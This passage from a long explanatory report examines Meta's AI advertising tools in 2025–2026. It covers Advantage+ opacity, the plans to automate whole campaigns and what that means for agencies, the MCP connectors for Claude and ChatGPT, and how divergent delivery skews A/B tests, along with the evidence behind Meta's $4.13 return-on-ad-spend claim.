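These percentages cannot be added together, because recall, clicks, conversions and ads quality are different measures. The groups of people differ too, since one gain may be for "targeted users" on Instagram and another for everyone on Facebook. So do the baselines. Luo and colleagues compared Lattice with the old separate models, whereas Meta probably tested the Adaptive Ranking Model against a system that already included Lattice and GEM. Some of the figures also overlap. The 4.3% that Xiong and colleagues reported comes from sequence learning, which is part of GEM, so adding it to GEM's gains could count the same conversions twice.

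Even Meta's own totals are hard to reconcile. A week after Li announced the 15.7% and 8.3%, Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) put the cumulative gains on Facebook at 3% for conversions and 3.5% for clicks, and likewise credited sequence learning and other improvements to the models. The post does not give the period its figures cover, but it may be using older results, since the 3.5% matches a figure Meta reported for the last quarter of 2025.

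None of these figures measures incremental sales, either, because Meta compared one model with another and counted the conversions.

### The black-box complaint

Advertisers often complain that Advantage+ is a black box, because they supply a budget and ads and get results with little explanation. Wiltz (2026) writes in *The Meta Lattice update is driving real performance lift across Meta*, an article for the marketing agency Brainlabs, that some advertisers are seeing gains while others "doing the exact same things" are not.

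If one of the lamp shop's pictures gets almost no impressions, retrieval may have dropped it, ranking may have predicted few sales, or the picture may have kept losing auctions to higher bidders. The owner would need a different picture in some of these cases and a higher bid in others, but the sales report looks the same in all of them. With manual ad sets, she could at least see whether students or people working from home had bought more lamps. Nearly identical ads can also get different results. *LLM Retrieval for Stable and Predictable Ad Recommendations* (2026) treats this as a fault in retrieval and proposes using a language model to group ads by meaning, so that the system does not pick one ad and miss another that is nearly the same.

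Some of the opacity comes from the technology itself, because a model that reduces a person's history to 2,048 numbers does not produce a reason that Meta could pass on to the shop. But Meta could tell the owner how often each picture reached the ranking step without explaining the model.

Meta argues for automation by citing results. On the July call, Li said that Underneat, an Indian clothing brand, saw a 13% incremental lift in purchases after switching from manual campaigns to Advantage+. That is one success chosen by Meta, and it does not help an advertiser whose results got worse. Meta has advised advertisers to supply more varied ads. Jon Loomer Digital's *Meta Andromeda* quotes a Meta post from April 2025 that recommends "creative diversification" over niche targeting. This makes sense for models that choose among pictures, but the owner still does not learn why a particular picture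 failed. Li came closer to answering the complaint when she said the new creative workspace would let teams "diagnose" their creative as well as generate it.

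## June 2025 to June 2026: the plan to automate whole campaigns, and the agencies

While advertisers complained that they could not see inside Advantage+, Mark Zuckerberg was planning for Meta to take over more of their work. In 2024 he forecast that advertisers would eventually supply only an objective and a budget. The Media Leader's *Meta's on a mission to become an advertiser's one-stop shop* pointed out that Meta would then act as both a media agency, which plans campaigns and buys ad space for clients, and a creative agency, which makes the ads.

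Zuckerberg went further in the spring of 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*. He described how a business would state the result it wants and the price it will pay, then connect its bank account. It would need no creative, targeting or measurement, "except to be able to read the results that we spit out". He said Meta had automated measurement first and then targeting, which left the creative. He agreed when the interviewer called the idea the "best black box of all time".

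In *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*, recorded at the payment company Stripe's 2025 conference, Zuckerberg suggested that Meta could make and test 4,000 versions of an ad. At $1,000 per version, the same rate as the $100,000 test of 100 pictures, this would cost the lamp shop $4 million. He also said that businesses working with a creative agency would probably keep doing so.

### The 2025 report and agency shares

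On 2 June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Meta aimed to let brands fully automate their ads by the end of 2026. This deadline was not a public commitment by Meta. According to EMARKETER's *AI-driven ad creation could give Meta more control, decrease need for agencies*, a company would supply a product and a budget, and AI would generate the pictures, video and text, choose who saw the ad, and show different people different versions.

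Shares in the French agency group Publicis and its British rival WPP fell by around 4% each, according to Reuters' *Publicis and WPP drop after WSJ report* (2025). Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Aims To Fully Automate Advertising With AI By 2026* (2025) reported that Omnicom was down 3.2% and Interpublic 1.9% in morning trading in New York. The sector was already struggling. After WPP's chief executive, Mark Read, announced that he was leaving, Crowther's *The ad agencies are staring down the barrel of AI* (2025) reported that all six big agency groups had lost value that year, with WPP down more than a third.

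Analysts at the bank Berenberg blamed the agencies' troubles on both AI and structural problems at individual companies, according to Pham (2026), in *Ad Agencies Are a Buying Opportunity in AI Era, Berenberg Says*. By June 2026 they thought investors had overreacted, and they recommended buying WPP, Publicis and Havas.

Creative executives were calmer than investors. "It's not new," Rachael Datz of the WPP agency VML told Digiday for *Meta's AI ad plan raises stakes* (2025). But the article warned that agencies could find it harder to keep and win clients.

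### Letting Claude and ChatGPT run campaigns

Meta next automated tasks involved in running ads. In October 2025 it announced an AI assistant in Ads Manager that helps with targeting and account problems, as ETCentric's *Meta Boosts AI Ad Tools* reported. In April 2026 Meta made it easier to set up the software that reports sales to the company.

On 29 April 2026 Meta also released a public test version of connectors that let other companies' AI assistants, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, work directly in an advertiser's account. The connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in 2024 for linking AI systems to outside data and software.

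If the owner of the lamp shop connects Claude to her account, Meta's server gives Claude a list of tools with a description of each. When she asks which picture sold the most lamps last week, Claude picks the reporting tool, fills in the dates and gets the figures. If she then tells it to pause the weakest picture, Claude calls an editing tool and the server changes the live campaign.

PPC Land's *Meta opens its ad system to Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) lists four functions at launch: reporting, creating and editing campaigns, managing product catalogues, and checking the quality of the data businesses send to Meta. Google's and Amazon's equivalents were mainly read-only at first. By July, according to Meta's *Ads MCP Server* (2026), an assistant could also set up A/B tests and conversion lift studies, Meta's name for experiments with a control group.

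An assistant that edits campaigns can damage them by changing them too often. A large change to an ad set's budget, bid, audience or creative can restart its "learning phase", which typically lasts for 50 conversions. A shop with 100 purchases a week needs three and a half days to complete this phase, so it might never finish if an assistant adjusts the budget every other day. A Meta employee who promoted the connectors on LinkedIn told users to remind their assistants about the learning phase.

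Some advertisers believed Meta had banned accounts for using automation. One commenter on the LinkedIn post called the connectors "absolutely worthless" unless Meta addressed the issue. Digiday's *Meta opens its ad ecosystem to third-party AI tools* found similar complaints involving Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but no confirmed link between the tool and the bans.

Meta lets advertisers limit what an assistant may do, for example by allowing it to read results but not to change budgets or creative. In July 2026, Meta opened its ads MCP server to any developer with a Meta app and let agencies set these limits for many accounts at once (Levitan and Patel, 2026, *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers*).

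The connectors do not give outsiders control of the auction or the ranking models. Tucker Matheson, who runs the agency Markacy, told Digiday that outside AI would be useful for analysis and creative testing but not for optimizing performance, where Meta's algorithm would "always be paramount". Jacob Bourne, an analyst at EMARKETER, called the connectors "a subtle lock-in move" because advertisers can adopt new AI tools and still spend with Meta.

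### One company in every role

The agencies' best argument starts from Zuckerberg's description. Meta sells the ad space. If it also makes the ad, chooses the audience and reports the result, the advertiser may have nobody independent to warn it that the ads are not worth the money.

An agency might have suggested the experiment that showed the lamp shop was probably losing money on its ads. An owner who has handed all her advertising to Meta sees only the reported return on ad spend of 3 and may well raise her budget. Meta could mislead her this way without being dishonest. Paying by result, as Zuckerberg proposed, does not solve the problem, since Meta would also charge for purchases that would have happened without an ad.

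Meta also has little reason to tell her to spend the money on TikTok instead. All six of the largest US social media companies now offer automated campaign tools, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's AI push at Cannes Lions highlights social's automation race* (2026). If a customer sees the lamp on both Instagram and TikTok before buying it, each company may claim credit for the whole $48. Someone still has to reconcile the companies' reports and divide the budget between them.

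According to WPP's transcript (2026) of an investor meeting at Cannes on 25 June, its chief executive, Cindy Rose, promised to maximize the return on clients' budgets in a "platform-agnostic way". Its chief technology officer, Stephan Pretorius, said that large clients had willingly given the platforms "an enormous amount of information and power".

But agencies have their own interests. Rose wants more clients to pay WPP according to their sales, as Jaguar Land Rover already does, and an agency paid this way also gains from a generous count of the sales it caused. Meta loses customers if its ads plainly fail. A shop that advertises only with Meta can switch its ads off for a month and see what happens to sales, but a company that advertises in a dozen places at once has a much harder time seeing the effect of any one of them.

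The connectors could weaken the agencies' case. An assistant that Meta does not own could compare results across several platforms and suggest a lift study, which is part of what an agency charges for. It would still rely on Meta's figures and need Meta to run the study.

### More of the same

Agencies also argue that a system guided by past winners will keep producing similar ads. Suppose the lamp shop has always photographed its lamp on a desk, and 1.1% of people who see its best picture buy the lamp. A tool that learns from those results will probably suggest more desk pictures, which might sell to between 0.9% and 1.3% of viewers. A joke about a student hunting for her glasses in the dark might sell to 0.2% or to 3%, but nothing in the shop's past results would lead the tool to suggest it. The shop can't test the joke until somebody thinks of it. If rival shops use the same tool, they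 may all end up showing their lamps on desks.

The repetitive captions that appeared while Meta was training AdLlama were a fault in one training run and do not prove that ads across Facebook are becoming more alike.

WPP's evidence is weaker than it sounds. Rose told investors that brands faced a "sea of sameness" and that, according to WPP's research, differentiation between them was at an all-time low. But she blamed decades of reliance on the same audience categories and purchase histories, a habit agencies shared long before generated ads. WPP also has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells services meant to make brands more distinct.

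Derya Matras, Meta's vice-president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, answered the objection in The Media Leader's *'It's not like we knowingly have bad ads'* (2026). She argued that if an analytical person and a creative person start with the same AI model, their versions will differ greatly within a few months because each will have given it different ideas. She also argued that human judgement will matter more because anybody can now produce average work for free.

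This is a reasonable answer for a company with creative staff, but it does not help the lamp shop, where a single button appeals because nobody has to supply any ideas.

### Meta's case for keeping agencies

Asked whether agencies should worry, Matras said "absolutely not" and pointed out that Meta hires agencies for its own marketing. She said handing the whole job to AI with one button was "great for small businesses" but would never be easy for a global corporation working with many agencies in dozens of countries. Nicola Mendelsohn, the head of Meta's global business group, called agencies "our critical partners" in Digiday's *Meta courts agencies with expanded ad tools while AI reshapes the industry* (2026).

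Matras is probably right about large companies for now. A global brand has to get ads approved by lawyers and local managers, and a better image generator does not remove that work. But the distinction she draws between small and large firms may not last. Zuckerberg told Stripe's audience that "maybe even a larger" business could one day start without a creative, and Mendelsohn told Digiday that Meta's current priority was to expand AI agents for larger advertisers. Neither executive's defence of agencies addresses the conflict of interest in letting the company that sells the ads judge their results.

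### What WPP and Meta gain from working together

On 23 June 2026 WPP (2026) announced that it would be the first agency group to pilot Meta's creative workspace. The two companies plan to build it into WPP Open, the platform WPP's staff use to plan, make and run campaigns with AI agents. Unilever, the first client, has early access and a say in how the product develops. In June the companies were still testing the integration.

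The deal gives WPP early access to a tool that might otherwise compete with it. WPP's teams could use the workspace for their clients without leaving WPP Open. Elav Horwitz, WPP's chief innovation officer, said the insights would cover "not just what worked, but why". That would partly answer the black-box complaint, but past results alone cannot show why an ad worked. If a brand's best ads all had yellow backgrounds and a discount, only a test that changed one of the two would show which mattered.

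Meta gets a way to reach the largest advertisers. Agencies buy most of the advertising at that scale, and they tend to be slow to adopt tools that disrupt their routines, as PPC Land noted. Meta also gets feedback from Unilever and WPP while it can still change the product. WPP risks teaching its clients to rely on Meta's recommendations, which would make its promise to be platform-agnostic harder to keep.

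WPP's production business has the most to gain or lose. Richard Glasson, who runs it, gave investors a simplified example based on the proportions of a real job for a telecoms company:

| | Traditional production | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Client pays | $100 | $40 |
| Outside suppliers receive | $80 | $0 |
| WPP keeps, before its own costs | $20 | $40 |

The client saves 60% and WPP's share doubles, at the expense of film crews, effects studios and other suppliers. Glasson said the proportions varied widely between jobs. The calculation also depends on the client still paying WPP the $40. Meta's first generative tools were free, and a client satisfied with what Meta generates has less reason to pay an agency for routine versions of an ad.

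In October 2025, WPP also moved towards small advertisers by launching WPP Open Pro, a version of its platform that smaller marketing teams and new brands can use themselves (WPP, 2025).

### How close Meta was by June 2026

By June 2026, Meta had automated most of ad buying but less of ad production. The tools could generate text, backgrounds and video from photos and other material that the advertiser supplied. Measurement was automatic for sales credited to ads, but not for incremental sales, which are those that would not have happened without the ads.

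The creative workspace brought Meta closer to the one-button product Zuckerberg had described, but did not deliver it. Matras presented it as a place for a company's media and creative teams to work together, which assumes that the company has such teams. Meta was also testing a built-in process for approving creative, according to EMARKETER. The workspace's brand memory learns a brand's look and tone from existing ads, which a newly opened lamp shop does not have. Although small firms have the most use for full automation, Meta named WPP and Unilever as the partners for its most advanced tool.

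## June 2026: the tools announced at Cannes

While WPP and Unilever tried out the creative workspace, most other advertisers could only read about it. Laguilles wrote that Meta had launched a set of tools at Cannes, but in practice their status varied:

| Tool | Status on 23 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Business Agent | Released on 3 June |
| Text inside images | Rolling out in Ads Manager |
| More languages for text overlays and voiceovers | Rolling out in Ads Manager |
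| Creative workspace, including brand memory | In testing with selected advertisers |
| Approval workflow | In testing |
| Ads assembled from product data | Due in summer 2026 |
| Creator Marketing Hub | Due later in 2026 |

Most of these entries come from PPC Land. Social Media Today reported that the text and language features were already rolling out.

### One round in the creative workspace

Selected advertisers open the workspace from the tools tab in Ads Manager. It includes an area for creative and media teams called Creative Strategy Space, according to Laguilles. Meta says the results of each test guide the next batch of ads.

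A hypothetical retailer has run 12 ads for a $90 waterproof walking shoe, six showing it on a muddy trail and six on a city pavement. The trail ads cost $24 per sale and the pavement ads cost $31.

The workspace starts from results like these and, PPC Land reports, shows marketers which ads are performing and why. Identifying those ads is easy because Ads Manager already reports the cost of each sale, but Meta has not disclosed how the tool works out the reasons. An image model could plausibly label what each ad contains, such as "trail" or "discount", so that the software can compare ads with and without each label. That comparison would show that the trail ads succeeded, but not whether the trail or a rainy month was the cause.

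In October 2026, Meta added more detail of this kind to Ads Manager with a "Breakdown" feature, which reports on specific elements of an ad, with some limitations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds individual performance data for ad creative*).

The workspace also includes notes on how people are responding to ads in general on each of Meta's apps. These give a shop with only 12 ads more information to work with, although rival shoe shops will presumably get similar notes.

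Next, the retailer generates new ads. Brand memory is supposed to make them look and sound like the brand's existing ads, and Social Media Today reports that the workspace also uses earlier posts as examples. The retailer can then refine the result by defining the brand. Meta has not disclosed how precise that definition can be, so it is unclear whether the retailer can ban a phrase or specify an exact shade of green.

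Meta also has not disclosed how brand memory works. The software could give the image and text models a written description of the brand and a few old ads with each request. Or Meta could further train a copy of the models on each brand's ads, which might capture the style more closely but would cost more and be harder to correct. The first method seems more likely because the product is meant for many advertisers and lets marketers edit the brand definition.

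Brand memory depends on how well the old ads represent the brand. If ten of the retailer's 12 ads promoted a clearance sale, the tool may present the brand as a discounter. PPC Land interpreted the feature as a response to the AI-altered REI bicycle ad in the news that week, but information about a brand's tone does not prevent an image model from distorting a bicycle wheel.

Alex Schultz, Meta's chief marketing officer, argued on LinkedIn on 17 June that generated ads were already good enough. He wrote that even experienced creatives could not tell them from human-made ads in tests of direct-response advertising, which asks people to act at once. Those tests concern how the ads look, so a retailer would still have to find out whether they sell its products.

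### Words, languages and approval

Meta's earlier text tool wrote headlines and captions, and the new version also writes text that appears inside the picture. It uses past results and what Meta knows about the business to suggest different angles, so the retailer might get "Dry feet at mile ten" for one picture and "From the office to the hill" for another. A false claim inside a picture is harder to fix than one in a caption, because the retailer needs a new picture.

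Meta also added translation of text overlays into Portuguese, French, German, Italian and Indonesian, and of voiceovers into those five languages plus Hindi, Arabic, Chinese, Polish, Dutch and Turkish. Unless Meta already translates overlays into Polish, a Polish version of the shoe video could have a Polish voiceover and English text. The retailer would also need to check prices and shoe sizes, which vary by country.

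The approval workflow lets a team review changes to an ad inside Meta's tool instead of by email or in separate software. PPC Land describes colleagues giving feedback and agreeing on changes, but Social Media Today's wording could also mean that the tool itself gives the feedback.

### Testing the new ads

The retailer now has a new trail ad and a new ad showing the shoe on a commuter. Meta has not disclosed how the workspace compares them, and the two obvious methods can give very different results.

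The simplest way is to put both ads in one ad set and let Meta's delivery system give more impressions to the one it predicts will do better. Suppose each ad sells shoes to 2% of the people who see it. After 200 impressions each, the trail ad has six sales and the commuter ad has two, which can easily happen by chance. If the trail ad then gets 90% of the next 9,600 impressions, it will finish with about 179 sales and the commuter ad with about 21.

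The conversion rates, 2.0% and 1.8%, are much closer than those totals, which make the trail ad look far better. But the commuter ad had so few sales that its true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 2.6%.

Shifting the budget early makes sense for a retailer that only wants sales. If the commuter ad's true rate were 1%, the same approach would sell about 188 pairs over the 10,000 impressions. An even split would sell 150, about 38 fewer, but it would test the ads properly.

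The second way is a randomized A/B test with equal budgets. Meta released a tool for this in 2025, and Jon Loomer Digital's *Meta’s Creative Testing Tool* explains how it works:

1. The advertiser creates between two and five new ads. The tool cannot test ads that already exist.
2. The advertiser sets aside part of the budget, which Meta recommends keeping to 20% or less.
3. The advertiser chooses a measure, such as cost per purchase, and a length. The default seems to be seven days, and Search Engine Journal gives the maximum as 30.
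4. Meta spends a similar amount on each ad and shows each person only one of them.
5. When the test ends, the ads keep running, but Meta goes back to dividing the money as its system sees fit. The winner of the test may not get the most.

A good test is expensive for a small shop. Jon Loomer Digital recommends at least 50 conversions in a week, ideally with close to 50 from the best ad alone. If the shoe retailer spends $25 on ads per sale, 50 sales for each of five ads would cost $6,250. To keep the test to 20% of its budget, the retailer would have to spend more than $31,000 that week.

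Even with 50 sales per ad, luck can still change the results a lot. If five ads are equally good and each is expected to sell 50 pairs, the best of them will typically sell about 58, which makes it look 16% better than average. With 20 equally good ads, the top one will typically sell about 63.

The day after the Cannes announcement, *Meta outlines best practices for AI-generated multimedia ads* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Meta's tools were meant to help advertisers generate several variations and find the best fit. But the more variations an advertiser tries, the more its best result depends on luck, unless it also spends more on each one. Jon Loomer Digital (2026) recommends testing in stages instead of trying 20 ads at once.

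Meta says the workspace turns results into creative decisions "in real time", but a week-long test cannot give final results that quickly. The workspace must either wait for its tests to finish or use early results that may be due to chance. Meta has not disclosed which it does.

### Divergent delivery

Even a large A/B test with equal budgets can mislead the retailer, because Meta randomizes only who may see each ad, not who actually sees it.

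*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) explains the process. Meta randomly assigns each person to one of the ads. If the other ad would have won the auction, Meta withholds it and shows the next best ad. But the assigned ad still has to win an auction, so Meta's models may show the trail ad mostly to hikers in its group and the commuter ad mostly to office workers in its group. Researchers call this divergent delivery.

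Say likely buyers convert at 3% and everyone else at 1%, whichever ad they see. The two ads are equally persuasive. Meta's system shows the trail ad mostly to likely buyers, who make up 80% of its viewers but only 20% of the commuter ad's:

**Trail ad: (80% × 3%) + (20% × 1%) = 2.6%**

**Commuter ad: (20% × 3%) + (80% × 1%) = 1.4%**

Over 10,000 impressions each, the trail ad sells 260 pairs and the commuter ad sells 140. Luck could not plausibly explain a gap this large, so the trail ad would win a standard statistical test. A bigger budget would only make the retailer more confident that the trail picture was better.

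A better ad can even lose. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, give an example with two kinds of people, "Poets" and "Quants", and two ads, one built around words and the other around numbers. The scores below measure lift, the extra response that each ad causes:

| | Lift among Poets | Lift among Quants | Quants' share of viewers | Overall lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words ad | **12** | **31** | 42% | 20 |
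| Numbers ad | 8 | 29 | 74% | **24** |

The words ad works better on both groups, but the numbers ad gets the higher overall score because more of its viewers are Quants, who respond well to either ad. If Quants made up 57% of the viewers of both ads, the words ad would win 23 to 20. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

It requires a small difference between the ads, a large difference between the groups, and a large enough gap between the two audiences. The difference between ads generated from the same brand memory could easily be small enough.

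Braun and Schwartz also argue that reversals are more likely in a test than in an ordinary campaign. Normally the system can stop showing a weak ad, but in a test it has to keep showing it, so it targets the people most likely to respond. Those people may be likely to respond to any ad.

### How uneven the audiences are

Braun and Schwartz came across the problem in 2018, while helping the City of Detroit recruit staff. They tested 12 job ads and two public service ads on Facebook and Instagram. In three weeks, Facebook showed the ads 533,161 times to 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads for a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of those who saw ads for a patrol officer, although the researchers had chosen the same audience for all the ads.

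That gap is small. If women converted at 3% and men at 1%, it would make one of two equally persuasive ads look about 5% better than the other. But gender is one of the few traits that Facebook reports to advertisers, and Braun and Schwartz could not see the others.

Burtch and colleagues had access to far more data because four of the five are Meta employees, one of them part-time. They compared the audiences in 181,890 A/B tests from the spring of 2025, using 14 ordinary traits, such as age and location, and the 72 numbers that Meta's ranking models use to summarize a person.

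In 22% of these comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful gap. For a trait that half of people have, a gap that size means 55% of one audience has it and 45% of the other does. If being a likely buyer were such a trait, the two shoe ads would score 2.1% and 1.9%. The 80/20 split is much more extreme, so a typical test will be less distorted. Still, a false difference of about 10% is enough to make the worse of two similar ads win.

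Some of the imbalance arose because advertisers had deliberately given the two sides of a test different audiences or budgets. When Burtch and colleagues kept only tests with the same goal, audience, budget and bidding on both sides, the imbalance shrank but did not disappear. Among tests aimed at conversions, the kind the shoe retailer would run, 14.4% of the gaps were still above the threshold, compared with about 5% for campaigns aimed only at brand awareness.

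They also examined 3,204 lift tests, which have a control group. Only 0.16% of the gaps in those tests were above the threshold. Meta puts both groups through the same selection process and removes the ad for the control group at the last moment, so the two groups stay alike.

However, a lift test does not show which of two ads is better. The retailer could run one for each ad and reliably estimate the extra sales each produced among its own viewers. But Braun and Schwartz point out that comparing the two estimates would have the same problem, because the two groups of viewers would still differ.

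Strict settings can help balance the audiences. Burtch and colleagues found no clear imbalance in 20 past tests and one of their own. All 21 used single still images and the same settings for both ads, aimed for awareness or reach rather than sales, and showed each person the ad about once. The researchers caution that no settings guarantee balance. As a rough check, they recommend comparing the age and gender of each ad's viewers, though a match does not prove that the audiences are alike in other ways.

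These settings would not suit the shoe retailer very well. A campaign optimized for reach does not target people who want walking shoes, so it would probably produce too few sales to show which ad worked better.

### What the loop would learn

Burtch and colleagues say divergent delivery is intentional and useful. An advertiser who plans to run the winning ad on Facebook wants to know how it will do there when Meta's system chooses the viewers. Braun and Schwartz agree that this can be a good reason to use such a test, provided the system behaves the same way afterwards. They object when people use the results to learn what makes an ad persuasive. One Fortune 500 company told them that it tests creative online and applies the results to television. *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), the American Marketing Association's summary of their study, criticizes presenting such results as if they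 came from balanced experiments.

The creative workspace can use test results to help the retailer choose which ad to run next week, and the scores of 2.6% and 1.4% are informative for that choice. It also uses results to generate new ads, but the scores are a poor guide for that.

Suppose the tool's analysis credits trail scenes with selling more shoes, and it suggests four more trail ads. Meta's system shows those mostly to hikers too, they also score about 2.6%, and the retailer takes this as confirmation. But the scores reflect which pictures the system shows to likely buyers, so after a few rounds the retailer has no commuter ads left, even though they would have done just as well with the same viewers.

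It could also lead the retailer to the ad that brings in fewer extra sales. Say 2.8% of likely buyers would have bought the shoes without seeing an ad, and so would 0.4% of everyone else. An ad then adds only 0.2 percentage points among likely buyers but 0.6 among the others. Over 10,000 impressions each:

| | Sales in the report | Sales caused by the ad |
|---|---|---|
| Trail ad | **260** | 28 |
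| Commuter ad | 140 | **52** |

The retailer would drop the ad that had brought in nearly twice as many new sales. These numbers are invented, and in a real campaign likely buyers might also be the easiest to persuade. An A/B test cannot show whether they are, because it has no control group.

Meta could correct for much of this because it has data on viewers that advertisers lack. It could compare the two ads separately among likely buyers and among everyone else, then combine the results as if both ads had reached the same mix of people. If that mix were half likely buyers, both shoe ads would score 2.0%.

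Braun and Schwartz doubt that platforms will ever switch off divergent delivery during tests, because it makes them money. Meta would not lose sales by correcting the results afterwards, though it might have to keep more records of how its system chose each viewer. Meta has not disclosed whether the workspace corrects results this way. This matters because, as Laguilles reports, Meta intends the new tools for marketers without technical expertise, who may not know to ask about corrections.

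### Ads assembled from product data

On 17 June, a week before it announced the workspace, Meta described a change that would make individual ads harder to compare. MediaNews4U (2026) reported that Meta would demonstrate its new shopping features at Cannes.

Advertisers running sales campaigns currently choose between ad types. Under the new system, due in summer 2026, they supply product data such as the title, price, availability and description, and Meta's AI assembles the ad it predicts will work best for each viewer in real time. One person might see a single shoe with its price, while another sees a video of the whole range. Republic World's *Meta Unveils New AI-Powered Ad Tools to Turn Product Discovery Into Purchases* (2026) described the wider set of tools as personalizing ad content based on people's behaviour and intent.

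Meta also plans to use the same data elsewhere, including in a shopping mode in its Meta AI app in the United States, the Business Agent's recommendations, and creators' product tags in Reels. The retailer would only have to enter its catalogue once, but an outdated price of $70 for the $90 shoe could then appear in all of these places.

Meta has not disclosed how the system picks a format. If it always shows the video to people it rates as likely buyers and the single shoe to everyone else, people who see the video will buy more shoes even if the video is no more persuasive. Meta would sometimes have to choose the format at random to learn which one persuades people.

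### Creators and chat agents

The Creator Marketing Hub will combine two existing tools: Creator Marketplace, where brands find creators, and Partnership Ads Hub, where they turn creators' posts into ads. The marketplace already lists more than 5 million Instagram creators, and Meta is adding creators from Facebook. The shoe retailer could search for posts tagged with its shoe, including posts by people it has never worked with. If a creator has given permission in advance, the retailer could run the post as an ad without asking again. It would then see the ad's results in the same hub.

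Net Influencer's *Meta to Unify Creator Marketplace and Partnership Ads Hub* (2026) cites internal Meta data from February, in which partnership ads cost 19% less per acquisition than standard campaigns and had a 13% higher click-through rate. Part of the difference may come from who sees the ads, since a hiker's post about walking shoes probably reaches more hikers than a standard shoe ad does. Brands may also save their best products for creators.

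When a customer messages a business on WhatsApp, Messenger or Instagram, the Business Agent can answer questions, recommend products from a catalogue, book appointments and complete sales. The business decides when the agent should hand the conversation to a person. Larger companies can build their own versions and connect them to outside systems such as Shopify and Zendesk.

Meta's main example was Trendyol, an online retailer that had previously used WhatsApp only for notifications. In its first week using the agent in Saudi Arabia, it had more than 15,000 AI shopping conversations. Its head of growth, Kutay Konakci, said in comments published by MediaNews4U that this was "not incremental" but "a new commerce channel", meaning that the change was a big one. The number of conversations doesn't show how many people bought something, or how many sales were incremental in the advertising sense,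 which means they wouldn't have happened without the agent.

### What rivals offered

TikTok's announcements were the closest to Meta's. According to EMARKETER's *Creators and AI took center stage at Cannes Lions 2026* (2026), new agents in Symphony, TikTok's set of AI ad tools, find suitable creators and content and identify who could adapt an ad for another market. They can also generate a campaign from an advertiser's goals and current TikTok trends, as EMARKETER reported in its article on Meta's tools. Google concentrated on YouTube, with new tools for analysing audiences and content and a plan to use its Gemini models to improve campaigns in Demand Gen, one of its automated ad products. Amazon gave more prominence to entertainment. Its own round-up of the festival, *6 biggest moments from Cannes Lions 2026* (Miller, 2026), opens with the former basketball player Shaquille O'Neal hosting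 a game show on Amazon Live.

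## June 2026: the claim that a dollar of ads brings $4.13 in revenue

To support its Cannes announcements, Meta said that a dollar spent on its ads brings the advertiser $4.13 in revenue on average, 25% more than in 2022. According to PPC Land (2026), the figure comes from a study of more than 1 million campaigns between 13 and 20 April 2026. Meta announced the creative workspace two months later, so the study cannot show how well the workspace or the other June tools perform.

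Meta took its method from *Learning, Sophistication, and the Returns to Advertising* (Tadelis, Hooton and colleagues, 2023), a working paper on an earlier experiment. It apparently took its baseline from there too. If Meta's 25% is the increase from the baseline to $4.13, the baseline would be about $3.30 ($4.13 ÷ 1.25), and Tadelis and colleagues estimated $3.31.

### How the 2022 experiment worked

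Meta ran the experiment in the United States from 11 to 17 April 2022. It covered about 210,000 advertisers and more than 700,000 campaigns, all aimed at purchases. Every advertiser had the pixel on its website and had bought ads from Meta in the previous 90 days.

Tadelis (2023), in *Targeted Digital Advertising*, a set of slides, explains the design with an advertiser that has a target audience of 100,000 people and a daily budget of $100:

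1. Meta sets aside 5% of the audience and 5% of the budget, which is 5,000 people and $5.
2. It randomly puts 4,500 of these people in a group that can see the ads and 500 in a control group that cannot.
3. The campaign enters auctions for both groups. When it wins one for somebody in the control group, Meta withholds the ad, shows the runner-up's ad and does not charge the advertiser.
4. The money saved goes towards ads for the other group, so the advertiser's total budget stays the same.
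5. The pixel records what people in both groups buy, whether or not they actually saw an ad.

A control group of 500 people would produce too few sales to tell a single advertiser much. Tadelis and colleagues therefore combined all the campaigns in one statistical model:

**a group's revenue = campaign effect + β × ad spending on the group + γ × number of people in the group**

The campaign effect covers what the two groups share, such as the product and the quality of the ads. The last term accounts for one group being nine times as large as the other. After these adjustments, β, the extra revenue for each dollar of advertising, came to $3.31.

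The ads raised the number of purchases by 25%. On that estimate, four in five purchases by people who could see the ads would have happened anyway, and the $3.31 figure excludes them. Each extra purchase cost about $10 in advertising. Each extra customer cost about $55, because the ads produced five extra purchases for every extra buyer.

The estimate probably misses some sales, since it covers only one week and only online purchases. Tadelis and colleagues mention an earlier study of a large retailer in which 93% of the extra purchases took place in physical shops. They therefore consider their result a lower bound. That makes sense for a chain with many branches, but much less for a lamp shop that sells only through its website. Ads may have led some customers to buy a lamp this week instead of next, which a one-week experiment would count as an extra sale.

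Four of the paper's seven authors worked for Meta and owned shares in it. The other three, including Steven Tadelis, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, were paid for part of their work under a contract between Meta and the consultancy Analysis Group. Meta employees also ran the experiment.

These ties are a reason for caution, though only Meta could have withheld ads on this scale. The researchers listed the trial in a public registry and explained their design in detail. Tadelis has also published results that advertising companies would not welcome. His slides report a return of minus 80% on one set of paid search ads.

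### Incremental or credited revenue

The $4.13 is probably an estimate of incremental sales, meaning sales that the ads caused. PPC Land calls it "attributable sales revenue", which could mean the sales that Meta's reports credit to ads, but it also explains that the method uses randomized experiments to estimate incremental sales. If Meta followed that method in 2026, the figure is incremental. Comparing it with the $3.31 from 2022 would also make no sense if it counted credited sales. Meta said its 2024 update of the figure came from a large randomized trial.

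This makes the $4.13 figure much stronger evidence than an ordinary advertising report. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023) used 15 US ad experiments on Facebook to check methods that work without a control group. Those methods overestimated the effect of the ads. In half of the studies, the estimated increase in purchases was off by a factor of three. An error that large could turn a true return of $1.38 into a reported $4.13.

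Even in a study with a control group, the measured return depends on what counts as revenue. In August 2025, Adweek reported that a former Meta product manager had accused the company, in a British employment tribunal, of overstating the return on Shops ads, which lead to a shop inside Facebook or Instagram. He alleged that Meta counted shipping fees and taxes as revenue. Meta rejected the allegation.

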